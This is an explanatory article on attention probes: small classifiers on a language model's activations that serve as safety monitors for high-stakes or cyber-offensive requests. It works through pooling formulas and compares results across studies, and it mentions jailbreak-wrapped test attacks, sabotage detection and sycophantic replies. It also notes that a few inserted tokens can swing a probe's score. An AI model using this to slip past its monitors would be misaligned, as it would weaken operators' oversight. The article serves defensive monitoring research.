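# Attention probes for detecting high-stakes and dangerous content in language model activations

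## What an activation probe is and what it is asked to detect

An activation probe is a small classifier that works on the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. It returns a score for one property of that text, such as whether it is in French or whether it asks for help with a burglary. The classifier learns from examples labelled by people or other models, while the language model stays unchanged. An attention probe is an activation probe that also learns which parts of the text should count most towards the score. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), safety monitoring is now a common use of probes in commercial systems, where they pick out the rare messages that could lead to serious harm.

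Probes began as a research tool. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, trace their popularity to a series of papers from 2015 onwards. In those papers, researchers tested whether a classifier could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from the activations of a single layer. If it can, the activations contain the information, but Barez and colleagues caution that drawing further conclusions requires care. In particular, the model may not use the information. This matters less for monitoring than for science, since a monitor only has to give dangerous texts high scores. But a monitor's builder still has to worry that the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied danger in the training examples.

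### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector, so the vector is a running total of the updates so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the vector for one token at one layer is an activation.

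Each layer updates a token's vector partly through an attention step, which draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for "it" can therefore carry information about a chemical named two sentences before. In the chat models discussed here, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's vector can in principle reflect the message up to and including that token, and only the last token's vector can reflect the whole message.

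*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) monitors Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available Meta model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. A 200-token message therefore produces 16,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers. A probe usually uses the activations from only one layer.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe is a logistic regression on one vector. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage by language models, describes this as the most studied form: one layer, one token, one set of weights. Write x for the activation, w for a list of learned weights of the same length, and b for a single learned number. The score is

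p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product w · x multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. For Llama-3.3-70B, the whole classifier has 8,193 parameters, compared with the model's 70 billion.

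To train the probe, the builder collects labelled texts (1 for dangerous, 0 for harmless), runs them through the language model, and stores the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for each dangerous example and −log(1 − p) for each harmless one. This loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. To use the probe, the operator picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it.

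The vector w is a direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. So a linear probe can work only if the activations for dangerous and harmless texts lie on different sides of a flat boundary. This seems to hold widely for at least one target, harmful intent. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a stable direction for harmful intent in 12 models from four architectural families, and 100 labelled examples per class were enough to find the direction.

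What a probe finds depends on both the model and how the probe's builder reads the activations. The same work compared directions from the last token with directions from the maximum over all tokens, at the same layer. The two were nearly at right angles, and removing the first left the second almost intact, so we can't conclude that each model has a single "harm direction".

A message has many tokens, but the monitor needs one score. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* includes experiments with a probe on the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, and with probes on an average over the tokens of the reply. A rule for getting one score from many tokens is called pooling, and the attention probe is one such rule.

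### Why a probe costs so little

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every conversation and classifies it. This can work well, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that it may double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe uses activations that the monitored model already computes to answer the user, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic, which for a linear probe is one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe needs roughly a million times less computation than a second model.

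McKenzie and colleagues state that the saving assumes the monitored model is already processing the same text in the same format. If an operator wants to add a question at the end ("is this conversation dangerous?") or rearrange the conversation into a different prompt, some model has to do more computation. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, which most customers who rent a model over the internet don't have. The estimate covers only running the probe, not making the examples or training it.

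### Four numbers for judging a detector

A probe becomes a detector when we set a threshold and flag the texts that score above it, so different thresholds give different detectors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of dangerous texts that the detector flags. If it flags 40 of 50 dangerous texts, the TPR is 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless texts, the FPR is 1%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lowers one.

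AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a probe's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random dangerous text scores above a random harmless one. Three dangerous texts and four harmless ones make twelve pairs, so a probe that orders eleven of them correctly has an AUROC of 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a deployed classifier with nine billion parameters whose AUROC was 0.94 but whose TPR was only 30% at an FPR of 1%. Studies therefore often report AUROC alongside TPR at 1% FPR, which is the share of dangerous texts a detector catches if users or reviewers will tolerate false alarms on at most one harmless text in a hundred.

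The base rate is the share of all traffic that is dangerous. If 100 messages in a million are dangerous, the base rate is 0.01%. The other three numbers don't depend on the base rate as long as the kinds of text stay the same, but it largely determines what share of the detector's alarms are correct. At a base rate of 0.01%, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% produces 80 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones per million messages.

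### What counts as high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues define a high-stakes interaction as a context indicating that a language model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. Their illustrations are general-purpose chatbots that give investment or medical advice. The speaker is furious in two of their training examples, but only one is high-stakes. That example is about negligence at a construction site that puts everybody there in danger, while the other is about a group of friends who can't decide where to have dinner.

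McKenzie and colleagues define "high-stakes" slightly differently in their paper and their forum summary. The paper's abstract describes interactions that might lead to significant harm, while the forum summary, *detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, describes situations where incorrect outputs could cause real harm. A routine summary of a patient's records is high-stakes under the forum wording, since an error could hurt the patient, even if nobody expects one. In practice, the labels came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which McKenzie and colleagues asked to rate each situation from 1 to 10 using its prior knowledge, without a definition. They acknowledge that the working definition is therefore whatever meaning of "high-stakes" GPT-4o applies, and they checked a sample of the labels by hand.

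The forum summary gives two reasons for detecting high stakes. First, mistakes matter more when the potential consequences are large. Second, high stakes go along with pressure, and earlier research had found that models under pressure behave more deceptively. The first reason doesn't depend on the second, which I think would be weak on its own. When McKenzie and colleagues compared their stakes labels with measures of deception in existing datasets, the two rose together in some, showed no clear relation in others, and moved in opposite directions in one.

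### Stakes, intent and output

A probe for high-stakes situations is not a probe for malicious intent or harmful output. The three are easy to confuse, but they can occur separately. High stakes is a property of the situation, malicious intent is a property of what the user wants, and harmful output is a property of what the model produces, which strictly speaking doesn't exist until the model has replied.

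| Case | High stakes? | Malicious intent? | Harmful output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks whether she can take two drugs together; the model answers correctly | Yes | No | No |
| The same patient asks; the model wrongly tells her that the mix is safe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone asks for code to break into a hospital's network; the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone asks for a cruel limerick about a flatmate; the model writes it | No | Yes, in a small way | Mildly |

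The distinction affects what an operator can sensibly do with a flag. Blocking the patient in the first row would make no sense, so McKenzie and colleagues treat a high-stakes flag as a reason for further processing. A flag for malicious intent might justify a refusal. The distinction also affects where to apply the probe, since a probe on the user's message can detect intent but can at best predict the model's output.

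Datasets can mix high stakes, malicious intent and harmful output. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on material that includes medical transcripts, where nobody means any harm, and prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful behaviour, and they used a single high-stakes label for all of it. Kramár and colleagues look for harmful requests, which is close to looking for malicious intent, but for one set of disguised attacks they counted a request as an attack only after a model judged the reply harmful.

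### The two main studies

Much of the evidence on attention probes for this purpose comes from two studies. McKenzie and colleagues, working largely at the research programme LASR Labs, published theirs at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They took activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, having picked the layer by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the remainder) with an early probe design. For training they had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short texts in English, French, German and Hindi. They then tested six pooling rules, among them the plain average and the attention probe, on six datasets from outside:

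- Anthropic HH-RLHF, conversations that involve harmful requests (2,984 test examples);
- Aya Redteaming, multilingual prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour (1,513);
- ToolACE, synthetic interactions in which a model uses software tools (734);
- MT Samples, medical reports (604);
- Mental Health, social media posts (540);
- MTS Dialog, conversations between doctors and patients (86).

While designing the probes, they also had separate development examples for all of these datasets except Aya Redteaming and Mental Health, which they did not look at until the end. They balanced every set so that half the texts were high-stakes, a far higher share than in real traffic. Balancing also left MTS Dialog with only 43 low-stakes texts, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of more than 2%.

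In their January 2026 study, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind monitored Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyber-offensive inputs, meaning requests for help in attacking computer systems. They did not monitor the model's replies. They chose this field partly because it is hard, since an attacker's request can look very much like a security engineer's and somewhat like ordinary programming. They took activations from the layer halfway through the model. They count 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Elsewhere they say they also trained on hard negatives, which are harmless texts that closely resemble attacks, but the count does not list them. They trained their standard probes without any long inputs.

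The tests cover nine conditions. Four measure false alarms on short everyday prompts, short hard negatives such as a request to explain the 2017 Equifax breach, multi-turn hard negatives, and harmless programming requests padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The other five measure how often a probe misses attacks that are short, multi-turn, buried in long inputs, wrapped in known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), or rewritten by another model as innocent-looking stories. Kramár and colleagues compare probes by a weighted average of the nine error rates, in which the false positive rate on everyday traffic counts ten times as much as a false negative rate.

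## How attention pooling works and how it differs from averaging

The texts in these two studies range from a single sentence to a request hidden in 900,000 tokens of code. The pooling rule matters more for longer texts, because the dangerous part may be only a few words.

### Five ways to combine tokens

Suppose a text has S tokens, each activation has D numbers, and x_s is the activation of token s. A linear probe with weights w gives that token the score w · x_s. A pooling rule combines the S token scores into one total, f, and the probe's output is σ(f + b), as it was for a single token. The common rules all compute a weighted average:

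f = α_1 (w · x_1) + α_2 (w · x_2) + … + α_S (w · x_S)

The weights α are never negative and add up to 1. Each rule sets them differently:

- Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, α_s = 1/S.
- Last-token pooling gives the final token a weight of 1 and ignores the others.
- Maximum pooling gives a weight of 1 to the token with the highest score.
- Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores: α_s = exp(w · x_s / φ) / Σ_t exp(w · x_t / φ).
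- Attention pooling has two learned vectors, a query q and a value v. The query sets the weights, α_s = exp(q · x_s) / Σ_t exp(q · x_t), and the value takes the place of w in the token scores.

The softmax function in the last two rules turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, so a token whose number is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The temperature φ, which McKenzie and colleagues set to 5, controls how much more weight softmax pooling gives to high scores. Their sixth rule averages the scores in every window of 40 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

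Written out in full, the attention probe computes

f = Σ_s exp(q · x_s) (v · x_s) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s).

The token's query logit is q · x_s, and its value is v · x_s. A token strongly affects the total only if its query logit is high compared with the other tokens' logits.

Some researchers pool the activations before applying the classifier. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), the attention probe computes a weighted average of the activation vectors and passes it to a linear classifier. This gives the same result as scoring each activation vector and averaging the scores with the same weights, since v · (Σ α_s x_s) = Σ α_s (v · x_s). The order doesn't matter for mean or last-token pooling either.

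The order of pooling and scoring does matter for the maximum. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) takes the maximum of each of the D numbers separately across tokens before scoring, which can produce a vector that no token had. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the weights are w = (1, 1). Each token scores 3, so the highest token score is 3, but the number-by-number maximum is (3, 3), which scores 6. The term "max probe" can therefore refer to different classifiers in different papers.

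### A worked example

Suppose a text contains ten tokens that indicate dangerous content, such as the words in a question about how to build a particular weapon. Each of these tokens has a value of +6 and a query logit of 5. Every other token has a value of −1 and a query logit of 0. We can compare a short version of the text, with 10 other tokens, to a long version with 990.

The mean score of the short text is (10 × 6 − 10 × 1) / 20 = +2.5. The mean score of the long text is (10 × 6 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.93. The long text contains the same dangerous words, but the probe classifies it as harmless.

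The attention probe gives each telling token e^5 ≈ 148 times as much weight as an ordinary one. In the long text, the telling tokens contribute 10 × 148.4 = 1,484 to the denominator and the others contribute 990, so the telling tokens get 1,484 / 2,474, or 60%, of the weight, compared with 1% under mean pooling. The attention probe's score is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 1 ≈ +3.2.

The table applies all five rules to the same token values, assuming that the text ends with an ordinary token.

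| Rule | Short text (20 tokens) | Long text (1,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +2.50 | −0.93 |
| Last token | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | +6.00 | +6.00 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | +4.62 | −0.72 |
| Attention | +5.95 | +3.20 |

The comparison is a little unfair because in practice each rule would be trained separately and end up with different weights. A softmax probe could learn larger values, which would sharpen its weighting. A last-token probe would learn to use whatever information the language model had carried forward to the end of the text. However, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of probes on models that make forecasts, argues that this information is compressed and filtered, and that pooling recovers some of what any single position loses. The maximum looks best here only because none of the 990 ordinary tokens has a high value by chance. Attention reduces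 the dilution but doesn't remove it, as the fall from 5.95 to 3.20 shows.

An attention probe also needs a rule for which tokens to include. Software usually processes texts in batches and pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, which would receive some of the weight if the probe included them. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* sums only over real tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a "detection mask", the set of tokens that the probe may use, and applies every pooling rule only to those tokens.

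### The mean and the softmax probe as special cases

If the query is a vector of zeros, every query logit is 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/S and the attention probe becomes a mean probe with w = v. If the query is a scaled copy of the value, q = v/φ, the tokens with the highest values also get the most weight, and the attention probe becomes the softmax probe. The softmax probe approaches the mean as φ grows and the maximum as φ shrinks towards zero.

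Unlike a softmax probe, which always gives extra weight to tokens that look dangerous, an attention probe can use different vectors for q and v. It can therefore give extra weight to a token that looks harmless if that token helps clarify the rest of the text. In "how do I kill a Python process?", the tokens for "Python process" may deserve more weight than the one for "kill".

The length of the query vector q affects the attention weights, as does its direction. Doubling q doubles the gaps between the logits, which concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. As q gets longer, the weights approach a limit where all the weight is on the token with the highest query logit, which may not be the token with the highest value.

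The first special case is useful in training. *ReLope* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, starts with a query close to zero, so the probe begins as roughly a mean probe and moves away from that only where the training examples push it. We can work out the push by differentiating the formula. Raising the query logit of token s changes the total at the rate

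α_s (v · x_s − f).

On a dangerous example, training raises the attention logits of tokens whose value is above the current total and lowers the rest. On a harmless example it does the opposite. The gradient for each logit is proportional to the token's current weight, which starts at 1/S in a text of S tokens, so a few informative tokens in a long text give only a weak signal at first. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* raises a related concern about training sets with few dangerous examples, because the probe has to learn which tokens to pool as well as how to score them.

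Starting from the mean gives training a sensible starting point, but the finished probe may still do worse than a mean probe on new texts. Training can also produce different probes from different random starting points. Fitting a mean probe is ordinary logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. An attention probe multiplies learned weights by learned values, which removes that guarantee. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* deals with this by training three attention probes and averaging their scores.

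### Why the score is no longer linear

If we double every activation in a text, a mean probe's total doubles. In the long text above, it would go from −0.93 to −1.86. The attention probe's total would go from 3.2 to 11.9, because doubling the activations also doubles the query logits, which raises the telling tokens' share of the attention weight from 60% to more than 99%. The attention probe is linear only if we hold the attention weights fixed, and they are different for every text.

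A token's effect therefore depends on which other tokens are present. Suppose we add five more tokens to the long text, each with a value of −1 and a query logit of 7. The mean barely changes, since they are only five tokens in a thousand. The attention score falls from 3.2 to 0.3, because each new token gets more than seven times the weight of a telling one. Ordinary text dilutes an attention probe's score less than a mean probe's, but a few well-chosen words can change it more.

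McKenzie and colleagues plotted the query logit and the value of each token in two real examples. In the first, both were high for "money" and "launder", and the probe classified the text as high-stakes. In the second, the value was high for "jammer", but the query logits were highest for "research" and "purposes", whose values were low, so the probe classified the text as low-stakes. A softmax probe with the same values would have given "jammer" the most weight.

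Plots like these let us break a score down by token, since token s contributes exactly α_s (v · x_s) to the total. But they don't show which words caused the score, because the activation for "purposes" also carries information from the words before it. A high weight on that token could reflect the whole phrase "for research purposes", or even earlier text.

### Where the attention probe came from

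Attention probes entered research on language models as a control in an experiment on sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, ideally features that correspond to recognisable concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025) tested whether a probe trained on these features beats a probe trained on the raw activations.

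Feature probes that used only the last token of each text won on 2.2% of datasets. Earlier work from Anthropic, which took each feature's maximum over all tokens, had reported a slight advantage for features. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 randomly chosen datasets, the features' win rate against a last-token probe rose to 19.6%.

This comparison gave the feature probe the whole text and the ordinary probe a single token. The Anthropic work had tried to avoid that problem by also taking the maximum of each raw activation number across tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly, and suggest that the individual numbers in an activation are unlikely to mean anything on their own. To help the ordinary probe use all the tokens, they trained a query vector and a value vector. When they added this attention probe to the baselines and let both sides choose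 between pooled and last-token versions, the features' win rate dropped to 8.7%. In a note on an earlier forum post about the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels report that the attention probe removed most of the features' advantage from using many tokens.

McKenzie and colleagues used the formula for safety monitoring later in 2025, crediting Kantamneni and colleagues. In August 2025, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an open-source research group, published *Attention Probes*, which studied the design itself and added multiple heads and a position bias. They cite the work of Kantamneni and colleagues as the earliest use of attention probes they know of. Kramár and colleagues also trace the version they tested on Gemini to that work, and they added a small neural network to it.

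### Several heads

A head is one query and value pair. A probe with H heads runs the attention formula H times, with separate vectors each time, and adds the results:

f = Σ_h Σ_s α_{h,s} (v_h · x_s).

The weights within each head add up to 1, so a single head averages the evidence it finds, while several heads can add evidence together. Suppose a cyber-attack request is dangerous if it both names a target and asks for working code, but fairly innocent if it does only one. A single head that gives both kinds of token a high logit and a value of +6 will score a short text at about +6 whether it contains one kind of evidence or both. If each kind has its own head instead, and a head outputs −1 when it finds nothing, the total is −2 for a text with neither, about +5 for a text with one, and about +12 for a text with both. A threshold between 5 and 12 can then separate texts with both kinds of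 evidence from the rest.

McKenzie and colleagues used one head, EleutherAI tried up to eight, and Kramár and colleagues use ten by default. The heads start from different random values, and training may push them towards different kinds of evidence, but nothing in the formula makes them specialise.

EleutherAI measured how widely the heads spread their weight by calculating the entropy, −Σ α_s log α_s, which is 0 if one token has all the weight and log S if all tokens have equal weight. In the long text from the worked example, the entropy is 4.8, about 0.7 of the maximum (log 1,000 ≈ 6.9), so the weight is spread quite widely even though ten tokens have 60% of it. In EleutherAI's experiments, this ratio varied a lot between datasets but generally rose with the number of heads, so a probe with more heads is usually harder to interpret. The weights of a single-head probe are sometimes informative.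 On a dataset of short biographies, for example, words related to gender received high weight.

### Position bias and the shared network

The basic formula takes no account of where a token is, except insofar as the activation itself contains that information. EleutherAI adds an explicit term. The query logit of token number s in head h becomes

q_h · x_s + r_h s,

where r_h is one learned number. This is a version of ALiBi, a method that language models use to adjust attention according to distance. A positive r_h favours the end of the text and a negative one favours the beginning. As r_h grows without limit, all the weight moves to the final token, so a last-token probe is another special case.

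Small values of r_h have large effects in long texts. If r_h is 0.01, the last token of a 50-token text gets about 1.6 times the weight of the first, other things being equal. In a 1,000-token text, the ratio is about 22,000. So a bias that hardly mattered on short training texts could determine the score of a long one. McKenzie et al. and Kramár et al. omit the term.

Kramár and colleagues pass each activation x_s through a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers of width 100 before it reaches the heads. An MLP is a small neural network that multiplies a vector by a matrix of learned weights, sets negative results to zero, and repeats. The output, y_s, replaces x_s in both the query logits and the values, and all heads share the same MLP.

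The MLP lets the probe score each token nonlinearly. A linear value can only add up contributions, so a token that is strongly about hacking can get the same score as one that is moderately about hacking and moderately about giving instructions. A unit in the MLP can stay at zero unless the sum of the two contributions passes a threshold, and other units can correct for cases where one is large and the other is missing. With enough units, the value can be high only when both are present. Attention adds a separate nonlinearity in how the probe combines tokens.

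A mean probe has D weights, where D is the length of an activation vector. Each attention head has 2D, split equally between a query vector and a value vector. The table gives the counts for Llama-3.3-70B, where D is 8,192, excluding the bias b.

| Probe | Parameters | Count for D = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, last-token, maximum or softmax | D | 8,192 |
| Attention, one head | 2D | 16,384 |
| Attention, eight heads with position bias | 16D + 8 | 131,080 |
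| Shared MLP and ten heads | 100D + 10,000 + 2,000 | 831,200 |

In the last design, the ten heads need 2,000 parameters, because their vectors have 100 numbers each instead of 8,192. Nearly all the other parameters are in the MLP. A probe uses each parameter about once per token, so its parameter count is also roughly the number of multiplications it performs per token. The more serious drawback of extra parameters is that the probe may need more labelled examples for training.

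### Attention in transformers and in vision

An attention probe uses a simpler form of attention than a language model does. In a language model, each token produces its own query, and the model compares it with a key for every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. An attention probe has one query per head and uses the same query for every text. EleutherAI describes this as cross-attention with one learned query token. In cross-attention, the queries come from outside the text they are applied to.

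A probe doesn't need separate keys. In standard attention, a key is the activation multiplied by a learned matrix K, and the logit is q · (K x_s). This equals (Kᵀq) · x_s, and since neither q nor K depends on the text, the probe can learn the vector Kᵀq directly. Likewise, standard attention uses one matrix to make the values and another to produce the output, but a probe's output is a single number, so one vector can replace both matrices.

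Researchers in computer vision reached the same simplification. Their frozen models divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each, and "attentive probing" learns how to pool these vectors. They use the probe to measure how good a pretrained model's representations are, whereas a safety monitor needs the classifier itself. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) argues that the usual linear probe underrates models that store their information in the patch vectors rather than in one summary vector.

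That paper compares about a dozen pooling methods and counts the parameters each one learns. For vectors of 8,192 numbers, its formulas give about 134 million parameters for the queries and keys in the fullest version of cross-attention. Learning the query directly reduces this to 67 million. If the key matrix is also absorbed into the query, each query needs only 8,192 parameters, or 81,920 for ten queries. The paper warns against dropping the key matrix and giving each head only its own slice of the vector. This noticeably reduced accuracy in its experiments, because each query then interacts with only part of the representation. The attention probes for language models avoid this problem because every query covers the full vector.

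The paper's method concatenates the pooled vectors from all queries and passes them to a linear classifier. If the classifier has a single output, this is equivalent to summing separate heads, so the vision method computes the same kind of function as a multi-head probe without position bias. The simplest method in the paper's comparison, AbMILP (2021), has one learned query and no other attention parameters. With a linear classifier on top, it has the same formula as the single-head attention probe. The formula therefore existed in machine learning before it was first used for language-model probing in 2025.

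The vision results also offer some evidence about what the heads learn. Queries whose weights focused more sharply on the object contributed more to accuracy, and different queries tended to focus on different parts of it. EleutherAI's entropy results don't show whether heads focus on dangerous phrases in text the same way, because entropy measures how widely the weights spread, not which tokens they fall on.

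### Updating the score token by token

A monitor may need an updated score each time a token arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can provide this by keeping two running numbers per head. It doesn't have to recompute everything, even though each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones.

Write s_j for the query logit of token j and u_j for its value. After n tokens, keep the numerator and the denominator of the attention formula:

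N_n = Σ_j exp(s_j) u_j and Z_n = Σ_j exp(s_j), both summed from j = 1 to n.

The score after n tokens is A_n = N_n / Z_n. When the next token arrives, the probe adds exp(s_{n+1}) u_{n+1} to the numerator and exp(s_{n+1}) to the denominator, then divides again. Dividing by the new denominator shrinks the earlier tokens' weights by the same factor, so the probe doesn't need the old activations and can discard them.

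We can also update the score directly. Since N_n = Z_n A_n, the new score is

A_{n+1} = (Z_n A_n + exp(s_{n+1}) u_{n+1}) / Z_{n+1}.

Let β = exp(s_{n+1}) / Z_{n+1}, which is the new token's share of the weight. Then Z_n / Z_{n+1} = 1 − β, and the formula becomes

A_{n+1} = A_n + β (u_{n+1} − A_n).

The score moves a fraction β of the way towards the new token's value. If the query is zero, β is 1/(n + 1), which gives the usual formula for a running mean.

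Suppose the long text from the worked example begins with its 990 ordinary tokens. After them, the score is −1 and the denominator is 990. The first telling token has β = 148.4 / 1,138.4 = 0.13, which raises the score to −0.09. The second raises it to +0.61, and after all ten it is +3.2, the same as the full formula gives. A mean probe would score the whole text −0.93.

The exponentials can cause trouble on real hardware. A standard 32-bit number overflows once a logit passes about 88. Kramár and colleagues therefore store the logarithm of the denominator, ℓ_n = log Z_n, and update it as

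ℓ_{n+1} = m + log(exp(ℓ_n − m) + exp(s_{n+1} − m)), where m is the larger of ℓ_n and s_{n+1}.

Neither exponent is ever above zero, so neither exponential can overflow. The new token's share is then β = exp(s_{n+1} − ℓ_{n+1}).

The total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the memory stays constant. A ten-head probe stores 20 numbers whether it has processed 100 tokens or a million. EleutherAI's position bias also works with this scheme because it counts positions from the start of the text, so a token's logit never changes after the token is processed.

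The method depends on the query staying constant. Kramár and colleagues note that it fails for probes that stack several layers of attention pooling. It would also fail for SimPool, one of the vision methods, which computes its query from the average of all the patches. If a language-model probe did the same with tokens, each new token would change the query, which would change the logit of every earlier token.

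## When learned pooling beats a fixed rule

The attention probe includes the mean probe as a special case, so a well-trained attention probe should fit its training examples at least as well as a mean probe does, but it can do worse on new texts. In the comparisons below, its AUROC is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than that of a well-trained mean probe, usually by less than 0.05.

### Where the evidence sits

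The evidence that a reply is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with a user's false claim, can be in a single word. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect such replies. In one example, a user says that Bishkek is in Germany. The honest and sycophantic replies are identical until the name of the country at the end, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the signal from the only word that differs. On arithmetic claims, which were not in the training data, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.825 with mean pooling, 0.847 with the last token and 0.861 with attention. In one reply, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer.

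A simpler probe did best on the arithmetic claims. Its weights are the average activation of sycophantic replies minus the average activation of honest ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.879 when applied to the last token but only 0.802 when applied to the mean, so a bad pooling rule can undo the benefit of a good method for finding the weights.

High stakes are usually a property of the whole conversation. When McKenzie and colleagues tested six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B, attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them, and the last token did consistently badly. They attribute this to the label often depending on every token, since only the top three rules take all tokens into account. That explanation is incomplete, because the last token's activation can also draw on everything before it, though it may not contain enough of the relevant information by layer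 31. On MTS Dialog, a set of conversations between doctors and patients, the two rules based on a maximum did nearly as well as the top three. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes there may depend on specific words, but that test has only 86 examples.

The layer affects how much information the last token holds. *ReLope* measured this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, using probes that predict whether its answer is correct. At layer 8, averaging over the text tokens gave an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.663 for the last token. By layer 24, the last token was ahead, with 0.820 against 0.764. This is plausibly because information needed for the answer accumulates at the last position over successive layers. If the same holds for safety probes, last-token pooling should look better in studies that use late layers. The evidence is mixed, since the last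 token also trailed at detecting high-stakes content in *Probing and Steering*, at layer 20 of 32.

Learned pooling can also help with images, where most tokens are irrelevant. In the same *ReLope* experiments, averaging over all text and image tokens at layer 24 scored only 0.729. An attention probe scored 0.841, beating an ordinary last-token probe by 0.021 over three seeds. This advantage fell to less than 0.001 when captions replaced the images. Across five image benchmarks and three models, the attention probe beat the last-token probe in 12 of 15 cases, with an average advantage of 0.025 over all 15. *ReLope* tests probes for answer correctness rather than danger, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to a safety monitor.

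Someone building a probe often doesn't know in advance which tokens will carry the evidence. EleutherAI compared pooling rules on Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, two small Google models, using two collections of datasets. Taking the mean over tokens generally beat using the last token on the first collection, which includes jailbreak attempts, banking enquiries, biographies and computer code, but the reverse was true on the second, called Neurons in a Haystack. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever fixed rule suits the dataset. On this evidence, learned pooling mainly protects against picking the wrong rule.

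### Attention against the mean

McKenzie and colleagues chose the attention probe for their later experiments because it had the highest average AUROC on their development data, at more than 0.95. On the test data, the softmax probe scored slightly higher. The development examples came from only four of the six datasets, so the change in ranking could reflect the different mix of texts, or chance. These results don't support a general preference for attention over softmax, and the mean probe scored only slightly below both.

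*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* found a larger advantage for attention on a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. The paper used the same synthetic training data and four of the same test datasets. The figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations.

| Probe | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.810 ± 0.009 | 70.2% |
| Softmax | 0.810 ± 0.013 | 58.5% |
| Small neural network on the mean activation | 0.811 ± 0.015 | 69.9% |
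| Attention | 0.848 ± 0.020 | 72.8% |

The neural network is a useful control because it receives the same averaged activation as the mean probe but has more parameters and can compute nonlinear functions. Its AUROC was almost identical to the mean probe's, so attention's advantage seems to come from weighting the tokens rather than from a more flexible classifier. The softmax probe ranked the texts as well as the mean probe, but its accuracy was much lower, which suggests that many of its scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

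In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) got the opposite result. They trained four probes to detect harmful replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The training data were prompts and replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and the test data were complete replies that Qwen2.5-32B had written itself. The mean probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.982, followed by the last-token probe (0.972), the maximum of rolling averages (0.971) and the attention probe (0.965).

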